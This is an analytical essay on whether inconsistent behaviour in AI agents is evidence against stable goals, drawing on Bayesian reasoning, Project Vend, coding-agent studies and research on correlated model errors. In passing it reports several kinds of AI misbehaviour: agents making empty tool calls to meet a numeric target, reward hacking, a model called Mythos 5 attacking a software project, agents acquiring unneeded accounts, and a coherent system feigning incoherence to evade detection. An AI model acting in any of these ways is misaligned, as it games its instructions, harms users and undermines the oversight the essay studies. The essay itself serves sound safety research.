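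A better survey could separate these explanations. Sohl-Dickstein proposed varying the definition of coherence to see how the result changes. For example, one group could rate how easy each entity is to predict, and another how reliably it overcomes obstacles. If the simplicity reading is right, only the first group's ratings would fall with intelligence. He also suggested replacing opinions with measurements, such as the share of its limiting resource (perhaps food or time) that an animal spends on things unrelated to survival and reproduction. That requires the researcher to know what each activity is for, and Sohl-Dickstein was unsure how to count play, sexual signalling or the time a charity spends raising funds.

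One of his practical suggestions depends on which of these readings is right. He thought that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, this would be a warning sign of the more dangerous kind of misalignment. But if people are really rating simplicity, an AI system could get steadily better at pursuing a goal while its coherence rating kept falling, so the warning sign would never appear. Even an accurate rating would not be enough to determine how dangerous an entity is, because, as the commenter gwern objected, powerful agents routinely destroy weaker ones that are more coherent.

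### Why a highly optimized agent should appear coherent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, argues on Arbital that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent to humans, which looks like the reverse of the hot mess theory. Incoherent choices can cause losses, as when an agent with circular preferences pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. An optimization process strong and general enough to produce a very capable agent should remove such losses. The agent need not know any decision theory. It may notice that it is wasting money, its programmers may notice, or training may reward the versions that waste less.

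Yudkowsky does not expect perfect coherence, because it would take too much computation. Suppose someone asks an agent for the probability that a theorem is true, and then for the probability that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma may suggest a proof of the theorem, leading the agent to give the pair a higher probability than it gave the theorem alone. Two statements can't be more likely to both be true than either one is alone, so a human who compared the answers would see the inconsistency.

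His claim is therefore that humans will not be able to name, in advance, a particular large violation that a sufficiently optimized agent will commit. A violation simple enough for a human to foresee would also be easy for the agent to find, and one that caused the agent large losses would be worth fixing.

This is compatible with moves that nobody can foresee. A human opponent may be unable to predict Deep Blue's next move, but they also can't name a losing blunder that it is about to make. It is also largely compatible with Sohl-Dickstein's survey, because an agent can seem incoherent to raters who don't understand its behaviour without making any mistake that they could predict and exploit. The two would conflict if increasingly capable agents kept making the kinds of serious mistakes that people could predict.

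AlphaGo's play in its fourth game against Lee Sedol comes close to an example. Once its chance of winning had dropped, it made threats that Lee could easily refute. Kierulf explains in *Wishful Thinking* that these moves lost points or at least used up future opportunities. A human who had seen this once could reasonably expect it to happen again when AlphaGo fell behind, even though it was one of the strongest players in the world. Later development seems to have removed at least the original error. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after Lee's move 78.

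Yudkowsky allows for such cases. A system might be powerful without being sufficiently optimized, for instance if its developers ran a fixed set of algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power and prevented it from improving itself. The process that creates an agent might fail to remove one particular kind of incoherence, though it would persist only if the agent also tolerated it. Some incoherence may do the agent no harm, so there would be no reason to spend effort removing it. The argument may not apply to some designs at all, and there may be a better alternative to probability theory and decision theory that humans have not discovered. He concludes that developers should not make an AI system's safety depend on its becoming coherent.

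He also acknowledges that he hasn't proved the final step of his argument, that people who can't predict any specific violation should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. But an observer may fail to predict violations simply because the agent's behaviour is too complicated to follow, and this would be equally true of a complicated agent with no stable goal. A beginner might not be able to predict RandomBlue's next blunder either, but can predict that RandomBlue will lose.

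### What can be checked when the goal is unknown

The explanation that an agent has a plan we cannot see fits anything the agent might do. An observer could have used it to explain AlphaGo's mistake at move 79 as easily as its strong move 37. If assuming such a plan doesn't make any action more likely than the observer already thought, no action can be evidence for the plan.

Sohl-Dickstein had seen the same problem in computational neuroscience, the field of his PhD. Experiments recorded so few neurons that they could not refute any theory of the brain, so contradictory theories survived for years. He worries that speculation about future AI is in a similar state. But an observer who explains every odd action as noise has no better support, unless they also show that the actions lead to the poor results noise would produce.

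Researchers could test both explanations by building a RandomBlue for the agent. An observer, either a weaker model or a person, forecasts each of the agent's actions in a simulated task. An imitation then carries out the same task many times, drawing its actions from those forecasts, so the observer finds each of its steps exactly as predictable as the agent's. Suppose the agent ends up with access to an extra account in 60 of 100 runs, and the imitation does so in 3 of 100. The agent's actions looked haphazard to the observer, but together they are producing an outcome that would rarely happen by chance.

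The comparison has weaknesses. The imitation's early errors may lead it into situations the agent would never reach, where the forecasts are poor. The agent may also just be more competent, and have obtained the account as a legitimate part of its work. Because the researchers are searching through many outcomes, they would also need to confirm the result on new runs.

Choosing the outcomes beforehand is easier if some of them would be useful for almost any goal. Someone who found a huge alien machine might not know what it was for, but could recognise strong pipes that keep their shape, or cables that carry electricity with hardly any loss. Similarly, agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same intermediate things, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. For an AI agent, these might include money, computing power, access to other systems or a way to avoid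 interruption. If an agent reliably acquires them when its task doesn't call for it, this is evidence that it has some goal, even if nobody can say which. Not acquiring them is weaker evidence that it has no goal, because a modest goal may not require them.

Observers who can score a situation but can't follow the agent's reasoning can mark each action they thought very unlikely, then score the situation again some time later. A skilled agent's surprising actions should turn out better than expected more often than those of an agent acting at random. If 30 of 40 surprising actions led to an improvement, chance would be a poor explanation, since 40 coin tosses produce 30 or more heads only about once in 900 attempts.

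A stronger observer can sometimes settle the question later, as KataGo did for AlphaGo's move 37. Developers could likewise have a new model re-examine an older model's records. But there is no stronger judge for the most capable system of its time, and the next generation's judgement may come too late to affect how people use the current one.

The hardest case is a plan that has not yet produced results. Someone who watched the first 400 moves of the 549-move win would have seen no sign on the board that White was succeeding. But they could have tried the same table on endgames that take ten moves to win, where anyone can see that it mates against every defence. Similarly, an agent's results on shorter tasks of the same kind are some evidence about a long task it has not finished. Without such results, anyone who believes in a hidden plan has to say what it will produce and by when, so that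 others can check.

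## When inconsistency is evidence against a goal

Much inconsistent behaviour is compatible with having a goal, because the system may benefit from randomness, have several equally good routes to the goal, or be following a plan that the observer doesn't understand. But an observer who always accepted such explanations would never discover that a system lacks a goal. Inconsistency is evidence against a goal when a system without the goal would be more likely to produce it than a system with the goal, and the evidence is stronger the larger the ratio between those two probabilities.

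### Comparing two explanations

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

odds after = odds before × P(pattern | goal) / P(pattern | no goal)

The odds are the probability that the system has the goal divided by the probability that it doesn't. P(pattern | goal) is how likely the observed pattern would be if the system had the goal, and P(pattern | no goal) is how likely it would be otherwise.

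Suppose a coding agent has to repair a fault, and an observer initially gives a 50% probability that the agent has the goal of repairing it. The probabilities in the following examples are illustrative.

In the first case, the agent writes different code on each run, and every version passes the same tests. The observer would expect different code from a system without the goal, and gives it a probability of 0.95. But most faults have several good repairs, so a system with the goal would also be likely to write different code, say with a probability of 0.8. The probability that the agent has the goal therefore falls only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95) = 0.46. This calculation leaves out the fact that every version passed. If a system with the goal would manage that 90% of the time and one without it 30% of the time, the probability rises to 0.72, so the pattern as a whole favours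 the goal.

In the second case, the agent repeatedly undoes its own progress and doesn't correct the damage. A system with the goal would rarely do this, so the observer gives the behaviour a probability of 0.05 if the agent has the goal. A system without the goal might do it half the time. The probability that the agent has the goal falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 0.09.

The figure of 0.05 assumes that the agent could tell it was making things worse. If it couldn't, 0.3 might be fairer, and the probability of the goal would fall only to 0.38. The observer must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A second, independent episode would reduce the probability from 0.09 to about 0.01, but if one misleading note caused both episodes, the second adds very little evidence.

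Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, carried out this kind of comparison in full for a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. One explanation was that the triangle is an agent, which heads for a balloon but makes mistakes at some unknown rate. The other was that it is a device, which reacts to whatever is in front of it and to its own last move. Starting from even odds, the paths they tried gave these results:

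| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another, if an agent must keep one goal | Device | 1 trillion to 1 |
| The same path, if an agent may change its goal | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |

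Perfectly regular circling was far stronger evidence against a goal than random movement was, because a simple rule predicts the circles almost exactly, while neither a simple rule nor a goal predicts random moves well. The last two rows describe the same path, which is overwhelming evidence both against one fixed goal and for a goal that changed along the way.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids like this one. Nobody can list every goal a language model might have, or every set of habits that might produce the same behaviour, so an observer has to estimate the two probabilities more roughly. The estimates are easier when the inconsistent behaviour has features that a system with the goal would have a clear reason to avoid.

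### Inconsistency that reaches the outcome

Variation in an agent's methods is weak evidence against a goal as long as the result stays the same. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, studied about 154,000 runs by 38 models, mostly on software problems. They tracked how much of a known correct repair was still missing from the agent's code at each step. An agent that wrote two-thirds of the repair and then deleted it all, for example, would have backtracked by two-thirds.

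Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved the same share of problems on SWE-bench Verified, but at its peak Gemini's average backtracking was about three times as high as Opus's. In one run, Gemini deliberately reversed a change, which exposed a second bug, and went on to solve the problem. An observer who saw only the reversal might have thought Gemini was acting aimlessly.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business over a long period, the inconsistency did affect the outcome. Some runs went very well, but others failed badly, even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model tested. A typical failure began when the agent misjudged its situation, for instance by believing that an order had arrived early. It then got caught up in a side issue or abandoned the business.

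An agent that wants its business to succeed can still have a false belief about an order, but it is much harder to explain why it would abandon the business. The researchers also found that the breakdowns were not directly related to the model's memory filling up, since performance usually stagnated well after that point. These runs are therefore good evidence that the agent did not have the goal of running the business throughout the simulation. They don't rule out that it had this goal until it became confused, or that it had the goal only in the successful runs.

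### Undoing earlier work

An agent that destroys its own progress is usually working against its goal, but it matters whether the agent then repairs the damage. *Termination Lag*, the study of every version of the code that agents produced during a run, found that in 3–31% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent broke it and then repaired it. In the 1–8% mentioned earlier, the agent never repaired it. For GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, the figures were 8% repaired and 4% unrepaired. In every combination of model and problem set, agents repaired broken solutions more often than they left them broken.

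The repaired cases hardly count against the goal of fixing the software, and the repairs are some evidence for it. The unrepaired cases count against it, but less than they seem to, because the agents never saw the tests that the researchers used to judge their code. An agent that replaced a correct solution may have thought the new one was better, so these cases are closer to the example with 0.3 than to the one with 0.05.

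After reaching a correct version, most of the agents used more than half of their later steps to check their work, for example by running tests. A system that doesn't care whether its code works would have little reason to do this, although a habit of running tests could also produce the behaviour.

### Mistakes the agent could notice and correct

Ignorance is a poor explanation for an agent's repeated mistake when someone has pointed the mistake out and the agent has agreed. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment with the evaluation company Andon Labs, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, and one of them asked whether this was wise when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after further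 discussion, announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius ignored other chances to make money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also kept charging $3 for a cola after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in a neighbouring fridge.

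This is strong evidence that profit wasn't the goal governing Claudius's decisions. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic reports that memory was a serious problem in the experiment. Claudius could keep notes, but the full history of the shop was too long for it to read at once, so it may have lost track of its decision about discounts.

The same evidence points towards another goal. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in so readily because of its training as a helpful assistant. Suppose an observer considers three explanations equally likely at first: Claudius wants profit, it wants to please its customers, or it has no goal that affects its prices. If the probabilities of agreeing to end the discounts and then bringing them back are 0.05, 0.6 and 0.3, the comparison gives:

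- profit: 0.05 / 0.95 = 5%
- pleasing customers: 0.6 / 0.95 = 63%
- no relevant goal: 0.3 / 0.95 = 32%

An agent that wants to please whoever it is talking to would agree with the employee who criticised the discounts, then give one to the next employee who asked. Its prices would be inconsistent because different customers wanted different things. An observer who tested only for a profit goal would correctly reject it, but might wrongly conclude that Claudius had no goal.

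### Inconsistency that persists under pressure

An agent may be careless or pick at random when little depends on its choice. If it has the goal in question, it should do this less often as more depends on success, at least where it can do better. If it remains just as inconsistent, indifference between equally good options is no longer a plausible explanation.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes something close to this test. The shop now ran on newer models, and the researchers gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, partly to put Claudius under more pressure to perform. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that every financial decision needed approval. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items.

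But the generosity continued in other forms. The shop issued three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits, although both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Cash rejected more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of running the shop.

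The shop eventually made money, though Anthropic thinks this may have been in spite of Cash. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a request, which suggests that some of the early losses came from skipping this step rather than from indifference to profit. The refunds are harder to explain as a skipped step, and they are evidence against the idea that profit took priority over being kind to customers. Anthropic similarly judges that the models made decisions less like hard-nosed traders than like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

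The experiment is a weak test of pressure on its own, because Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its faults, and the researchers changed several other things around the same time. A cleaner test would give an agent the same decision with $5 at stake in some runs and $5,000 in others. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, in which models did no better work for prizes they had ranked highly, came closer to this.

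### Sensitivity to irrelevant wording

If an agent's behaviour depends on a detail that is irrelevant to its supposed goal, something other than that goal controls at least part of what it does. Gupta and colleagues found an example while writing instructions for their coding agents. They wanted the agents to spend less time reasoning and more time using tools to do things like run commands and read files. With Claude models, setting a target such as "make 50+ tool calls" helped. The exact number didn't matter, because the target was only meant to encourage the agents to act.

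Gemini and Grok models given the same instruction often made empty tool calls, which do nothing to fix a fault, until they reached the target. The researchers got the balance they wanted by telling these models to use tools as much as possible, without giving a number.

The empty calls are evidence against the idea that the goal of fixing the software determined every action, but not against a goal of following instructions to the letter, which predicts them fairly well. A researcher could test for that second goal by changing a detail that isn't an instruction, such as the layout of the prompt. In the gene-ranking experiment described earlier, some models produced lists with hardly any genes in common when given two prompts that meant nearly the same thing. This inconsistency counts against a wider range of goals, because a model trying either to find the best genes or to obey the request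 would have no reason to change its list.

Inconsistency is evidence only about the part of the behaviour that changed. A model may choose different genes when a prompt is reworded but still return a list of twenty in the right format each time. The change in its choices is evidence against a settled view of which genes are best, but not against a goal of producing something that looks like a good answer.

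### The argument that optimizers are rare

Hägele and colleagues give a reason to start with much lower than even odds that a model has a goal. They point out that language models are dynamical systems, meaning their state changes over time according to some rule. Each token a model adds changes the text from which it predicts the next. Among all possible dynamical systems, those that optimize one fixed objective have "measure zero".

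This term is easiest to understand from geometry. A line across a square contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a point chosen at random from the square has zero probability of falling on the line. In the same sense, a dynamical system chosen at random would almost certainly not be an optimizer. Hägele and colleagues add that larger models are harder to constrain because they have more possible states and actions. In their blog post, they say that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They conclude that people shouldn't expect AI systems to act as optimizers without considerable effort.

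The argument is too strong if it is read literally as giving starting odds. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever the evidence, so even a system that overcame every obstacle for years could not count as an optimizer. A system can also have a goal without being a perfect optimizer, as James's frog did. In the geometrical picture, it only has to land near the line, and a strip one-hundredth as wide as the square covers 1% of its area. Near misses can still be very rare when there are many dimensions. If ten independent features each had to fall within the right hundredth of their range, only one system in 10²⁰ would qualify.

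In his critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM answered the argument by quoting a reply from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. The reply points out that systems that can write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. By the same reasoning, nobody should expect a language model to produce a readable sentence. The argument wrongly treats the model as a random choice from all possible systems, when training deliberately pushes it towards useful behaviour, including goal-directed behaviour.

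Sohl-Dickstein agreed with this reply and said that it was the point of the argument. Almost every interesting property, including acting as an optimizer, is rare among dynamical systems, so developers have to work hard to achieve it. RobertM had already conceded that this weaker claim might be trivially true, but added that it offers little reassurance, because the leading AI companies are making that effort. They want systems that can solve very difficult problems over long periods.

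Sohl-Dickstein thinks AI companies are working to reduce the total number of errors, which puts no meaningful pressure on how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance. He expects models to get better at achieving the outcomes they were trained for, but he wants to know how they will behave when they fail.

One part of the argument still holds. A rare property needs a cause, so the starting odds that a model has a goal should depend on what its training rewarded, not on a count of all possible dynamical systems. The odds should be low for a model that has only learned to predict text. They should be much higher for one that developers have rewarded for finishing many thousands of long tasks, at least for the goal of finishing such tasks. Someone who suspects a particular unwanted goal, such as acquiring money, also needs to explain how training could have produced it.

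Seeing an agent get around a few independent obstacles can also outweigh low starting odds that it has a goal, just as two wins could outweigh a strong initial belief that RandomBlue was playing.

Hägele and colleagues also expect inconsistency because uncorrected variation builds up over a long series of actions. This argument is better than the one based on counting systems, because an observer can check whether a particular agent corrects its errors.

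### Irrational agents and unusual goals

Every comparison so far has needed an estimate of how likely the behaviour would be if the system had the goal. That estimate depends on how well the system would pursue the goal, which can't be determined from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a similar result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, while studying how a machine might work out what people want by watching them.

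They describe an agent in two parts. The reward function represents what the agent wants. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. Claudius's month as a shopkeeper, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

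- It wanted profit but gave in to customers too easily.
- It wanted to do exactly what it did at every moment, and succeeded perfectly.
- It wanted nothing, and its planner would have produced the same behaviour whatever it wanted.
- It wanted to lose money, but its planner worked towards the opposite of whatever it wanted, with the same weakness for customers as in the first description.

More observation can't distinguish between these descriptions, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

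Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could express each description, and argue that this doesn't help. The second and third descriptions need hardly anything beyond a record of the behaviour itself, so they are about as short as a description can be. The first is longer, because it has to separate what Claudius wanted from where it went wrong. The fourth is about as long as the first, since it only reverses two parts of it. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the two empty descriptions, and can't tell an agent that wants profit from one that wants losses. (This holds for any reasonable programming language, though someone could invent a language that made a favourite description artificially short.)

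An observer therefore needs further assumptions to distinguish an irrational agent with a simple goal from a rational agent with a complicated one. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They concern what an agent is likely to want or how it is likely to go wrong, and the observer can't derive them from the agent's behaviour alone. People make such assumptions constantly, and they must share some of them, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

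The balloon experiment gave such definite results because it relied on assumptions of this kind. Orseau and colleagues allowed only four possible goals and one type of mistake, an occasional wrong step. If they had included going in circles as a possible goal, the first path in the table could have looked like the work of a perfect agent.

The figures for Claudius are also based on an assumption, which is that it was competent. A probability of 0.05 for bringing back the discounts is reasonable for a competent shopkeeper who wants profit, but for one who forgets decisions within days, it might be 0.4. If the other two figures stay the same, this raises the probability that Claudius wanted profit from 5% to 31%. A separate memory test would help to choose between these figures only if the tester assumes that Claudius was trying to remember, because an agent that fails exams on purpose could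 fail that test as well.

Unlike observers of people, observers of an AI system may know what instructions it received and what its training rewarded. Claudius had instructions to make a profit and training that rewarded helpfulness, so it is sensible to start by assuming those two goals rather than a desire to lose money. Someone who knew only its prices and refunds would have no grounds for preferring that assumption.

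## What inconsistency implies about the danger of a system

People who infer that an inconsistent system has no stable goal are usually trying to judge how dangerous it is. They conclude that it is unlikely to pursue a harmful goal effectively. This could be true even of a system that has goals, if it pursues them too erratically to achieve them. But the danger also depends on how powerful the system is and whether many copies of it go wrong at once.

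### The accident prediction

Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The first version of their blog post included the sentence "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI", as quoted in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. In the revised post, they still warn that a model may coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained into it. They advise worrying relatively more about this, and about reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developers wanted.

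Inconsistency is reassuring in one respect, as a co-author explained on LessWrong. If a model sometimes pursues a goal that nobody trained it to pursue, but the goal differs between copies and changes over time, the bad episodes will not combine into a sustained plan.

Suppose a harmful plan has ten stages, a different copy of the model handles each one, and each copy has a 30% chance of supporting the plan. All ten copies will support it only about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰). If each copy had a 90% chance, all ten would support it about 35% of the time. A plan that needs many copies to agree is therefore very sensitive to inconsistency.

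This calculation assumes that one unwilling copy ends the plan. If each stage can wait for a willing copy, the ten stages take an average of 33 attempts, and inconsistency only delays the plan. The outcome then depends on whether unwilling copies ignore, undo or report the earlier stages. A plan that fits within one run, like Mythos 5's attack on the software project in July 2026, needs no agreement between copies.

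Inconsistent parts can also make up a more consistent whole. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an organization's rules may direct many people towards a more coherent goal than they could achieve separately. Developers who connect many models through shared notes and mutual checks may get the same effect. Sohl-Dickstein later wrote on Twitter that losing control of a collection of hot messes seemed a worryingly plausible risk.

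He thinks incoherence has another advantage because it is less likely to take people by surprise. A coherent AI with subtly wrong aims might cooperate until those aims conflicted with human interests, whereas he expects incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development. Frequent failures do give developers a chance to notice a problem. But a reviewer of the post objected that a clever, coherent system could pretend to be less coherent, in which case incoherent behaviour would not rule out the more dangerous kind of AI.

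### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein also recognised that an entity might become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He suggested that, roughly:

effective capability = total capability × fraction applied coherently

Suppose total capability rises from 10 to 100, in arbitrary units, while the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The new system is half as coherent but five times as effective. The table adds one case where coherence falls just enough to cancel the growth in capability, and another where capability grows tenfold again and coherence halves again.

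| Total capability | Fraction applied coherently | Effective capability | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 8 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 800 |

If a system becomes ten times more capable, its coherence must fall at least tenfold for the system to be no more effective than before. A finding that coherence declines as capability grows is therefore reassuring only if there is also evidence that it declines this fast.

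The last column shows the capability that does not go towards the objective. It does no damage if it is unused, but if the system uses it for poorly coordinated activity, the amount of that activity grows from 2 to 60 to 800, and accidents can happen in more ways. On this simple model, a system can become both better at pursuing a harmful goal and more prone to accidents.

The commenter gwern made a similar point about insurance. Suppose the loss on each policy typically differs from its average by $1,000, and the losses are independent. With 100 policies, the total typically misses its expected value by $10,000, or $100 per policy. With 10,000 policies, the typical miss falls to $10 per policy but rises to $100,000 in total. An insurer therefore can't avoid one enormous loss by selling more policies. gwern argues that the worst accidents of powerful agents can likewise grow even if some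 trend partly offsets the agents' power.

Sohl-Dickstein thinks researchers can and should settle the matter by measuring effective capability directly. The existing evidence doesn't show how fast coherence falls. His 2023 survey produced rankings, which don't show how much less coherent one entity is than another, and error-incoherence describes only the make-up of a model's errors.

### Amoebas and general competence

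gwern's main reply to the 2023 post was a parody in which an amoeba worries about humans. The amoeba considers the possibility that a human might exterminate its kind while maximizing food production. It then finds that more intelligent creatures tend to be less coherent, and takes comfort from this. In reality, people kill amoebas by cleaning a kitchen or pouring bleach down a drain, usually without knowing it.

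According to gwern, the post relies on the premise that an agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. There are many counterexamples besides the amoebas. For example, the survey's raters placed the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet its laws bind most of the people who were discussing the post.

An incoherent system can still be dangerous. A person may have contradictory ambitions in life and still kill the amoebas in a sink by scrubbing it, which requires sticking to one aim for only a minute. Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherent AI to cause accidents and misinformation rather than to threaten human existence, which is a milder claim than that it would be harmless. But the amoeba example is a problem for his claim too, because an accident caused by a much more powerful agent can destroy whatever is in its way.

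gwern allows that a weaker premise might be true, namely that incoherence makes a powerful agent somewhat less dangerous than its power alone would suggest. Anyone who relies on this premise has to estimate how much less dangerous. They also have to avoid counting the same thing twice. If an agent's power is estimated from what it achieves, the estimate already includes whatever it loses by working against itself, and there is nothing further to subtract.

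The commenter who was planning for AIs about as messy as humans proposed defining "general competence" as intelligence times coherence, which is the same product as Sohl-Dickstein's effective capability. The commenter suggested replacing "intelligence" with "general competence" throughout the classic arguments for AI risk, and thought the arguments would then survive Sohl-Dickstein's objection.

The substitution works only if general competence keeps rising. The commenter expects it to, because training and the market both select for competence. An AI that is too incoherent to take over the world will also struggle to compete with more coherent products. Sohl-Dickstein similarly suggests that evolution preserves an increase in intelligence only if the animal uses it to survive and reproduce. He thinks this might explain why his raters judged living creatures more coherent than machine-learning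 models of similar intelligence.

Lauro Langosco, who also commented on the post, would drop the word "coherence" and ask how much influence a system has on its environment. People may be incoherent, but they build roads and helicopters, which would almost never arise by chance. On this view, a system that can bring about such unlikely outcomes is dangerous if nobody can choose which outcomes it aims for, even if its objectives are complex or changing.

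These proposals rightly move the discussion to what a system can achieve, but selection for competence applies mainly to the tasks that developers reward. A model could become very reliable at those tasks while its rare departures from them stayed just as varied, as one *Hot Mess of AI* co-author expects. General competence is therefore a more direct reason to worry about a badly chosen training goal than about a goal that nobody trained for.

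### Few errors, nearly all of them variable

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model whose errors have a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, the maximum. RobertM asks why that should reassure anyone that the model will not coherently pursue goals contrary to their interests. The co-author replies that this does seem a much better position, since any goal the model was not trained to pursue would vary between copies and over time.

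A concrete case with almost the same numbers helps to assess this exchange. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 0.1% of its runs, and the researcher records 1 for a harmful run and 0 for any other. The correct value is 0. Then:

- average error = 0.001
- bias² = 0.001² = 0.000001
- variance = 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999
- error-incoherence = 0.000999 / 0.001 = 0.999

In a million runs, this model takes the harmful action about 1,000 times. The score would be the same if it did the same thing every time, such as sending customers' data to one address. The co-author's reply assumes that the bad episodes differ from each other, but a high score on this record shows only that they are rare.

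The score also leaves out what happens within a run. Like the system that saves money in one run and gives it away in the next, this model could pursue its goal effectively throughout each of the 1,000 bad runs.

Testers could easily miss a harmful action that occurs in only one run in 1,000. The chance of not seeing it in 1,000 test runs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Developers may therefore notice an incoherent system's many trivial inconsistencies but miss the harmful one, which weakens the argument that such a system gives plenty of warning.

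A model with an average rate of 0.1% can also be likely to take the harmful action in particular situations. In one situation that Anthropic replayed, Mythos 5 began its attack in 83% of the replays. If a model is almost certain to misbehave in a situation that arises once in a thousand runs, its overall rate will be about 0.1%.

### Whether copies fail together

Suppose people use the model a million times a day. If the runs fail independently, the model will take between 900 and 1,100 harmful actions on nearly every day, scattered among different users. Suppose instead that a particular news story triggers the harmful action in every copy that reads it, and that such a story appears on one day in a thousand. The model will then take a million harmful actions on that day and none on the others. Pooling all the days gives the same long-run average and the same error-incoherence of 0.999.

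Independence also determines how well copies can check each other. If three copies must approve every payment, and each wrongly approves 0.1% of fraudulent ones, then one in a billion fraudulent payments will get through if the copies' mistakes are independent, and one in a thousand if the same forged invoices fool all three.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated the two kinds of error for copies of the same model. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The scatter between runs on any given question was independent, but for the typical model, about 91% of the variation in error came from an amount that all its runs on a question shared.

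Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%, compared with a possible 74–79% if the runs had not shared this error. When copies debated, the spread between their answers shrank by 93%, but the shared error remained.

These models' error-incoherence, as *The Hot Mess of AI* defines it, was below about 0.1. The models were fairly small and had extended reasoning switched off, so the result does not contradict the finding that errors scatter more when models reason for longer. It does show that we can't assume copies of a model fail independently just because their answers differ.

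Using different models does not fully solve this, because different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the published answers of several hundred models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

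Some of this agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Accurate models may also appear more alike because they get only hard questions wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found some evidence against this second explanation. They compared 130 models using a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would predict. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, but mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easier ones.

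Newer models also tend to err together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper estimates that the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Five small open models had much less correlated errors but were also far less accurate. Adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the correlation between the leading models' errors.

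Comparing models in pairs can understate how often they all fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs would predict, although 17 is a small number to base an estimate on.

These results are compatible with high error-incoherence in each model. Suppose a confusing question leads every model to answer correctly on some runs and give the same wrong answer on others. Each model's answers then vary from run to run, but all the models make the same error. Hägele and colleagues cite both 2025 studies and present their findings as complementary.

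Shared errors are not evidence of a shared goal, because two students who learned from the same faulty textbook will make the same mistakes without conspiring. They do matter for the accident prediction, since the word "accident" suggests separate failures that people can contain one at a time. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for what happens when many agents act at once:

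variance of the average action = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's deviations (the part of its behaviour that does not move the system towards the right state), and ρ is the average correlation between agents' deviations. The first term shrinks as agents are added, but the second does not. With σ² = 1 and 1,000 independent agents, the variance of their average deviation is 0.001. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 0.101, and adding more agents cannot bring it below 0.1.

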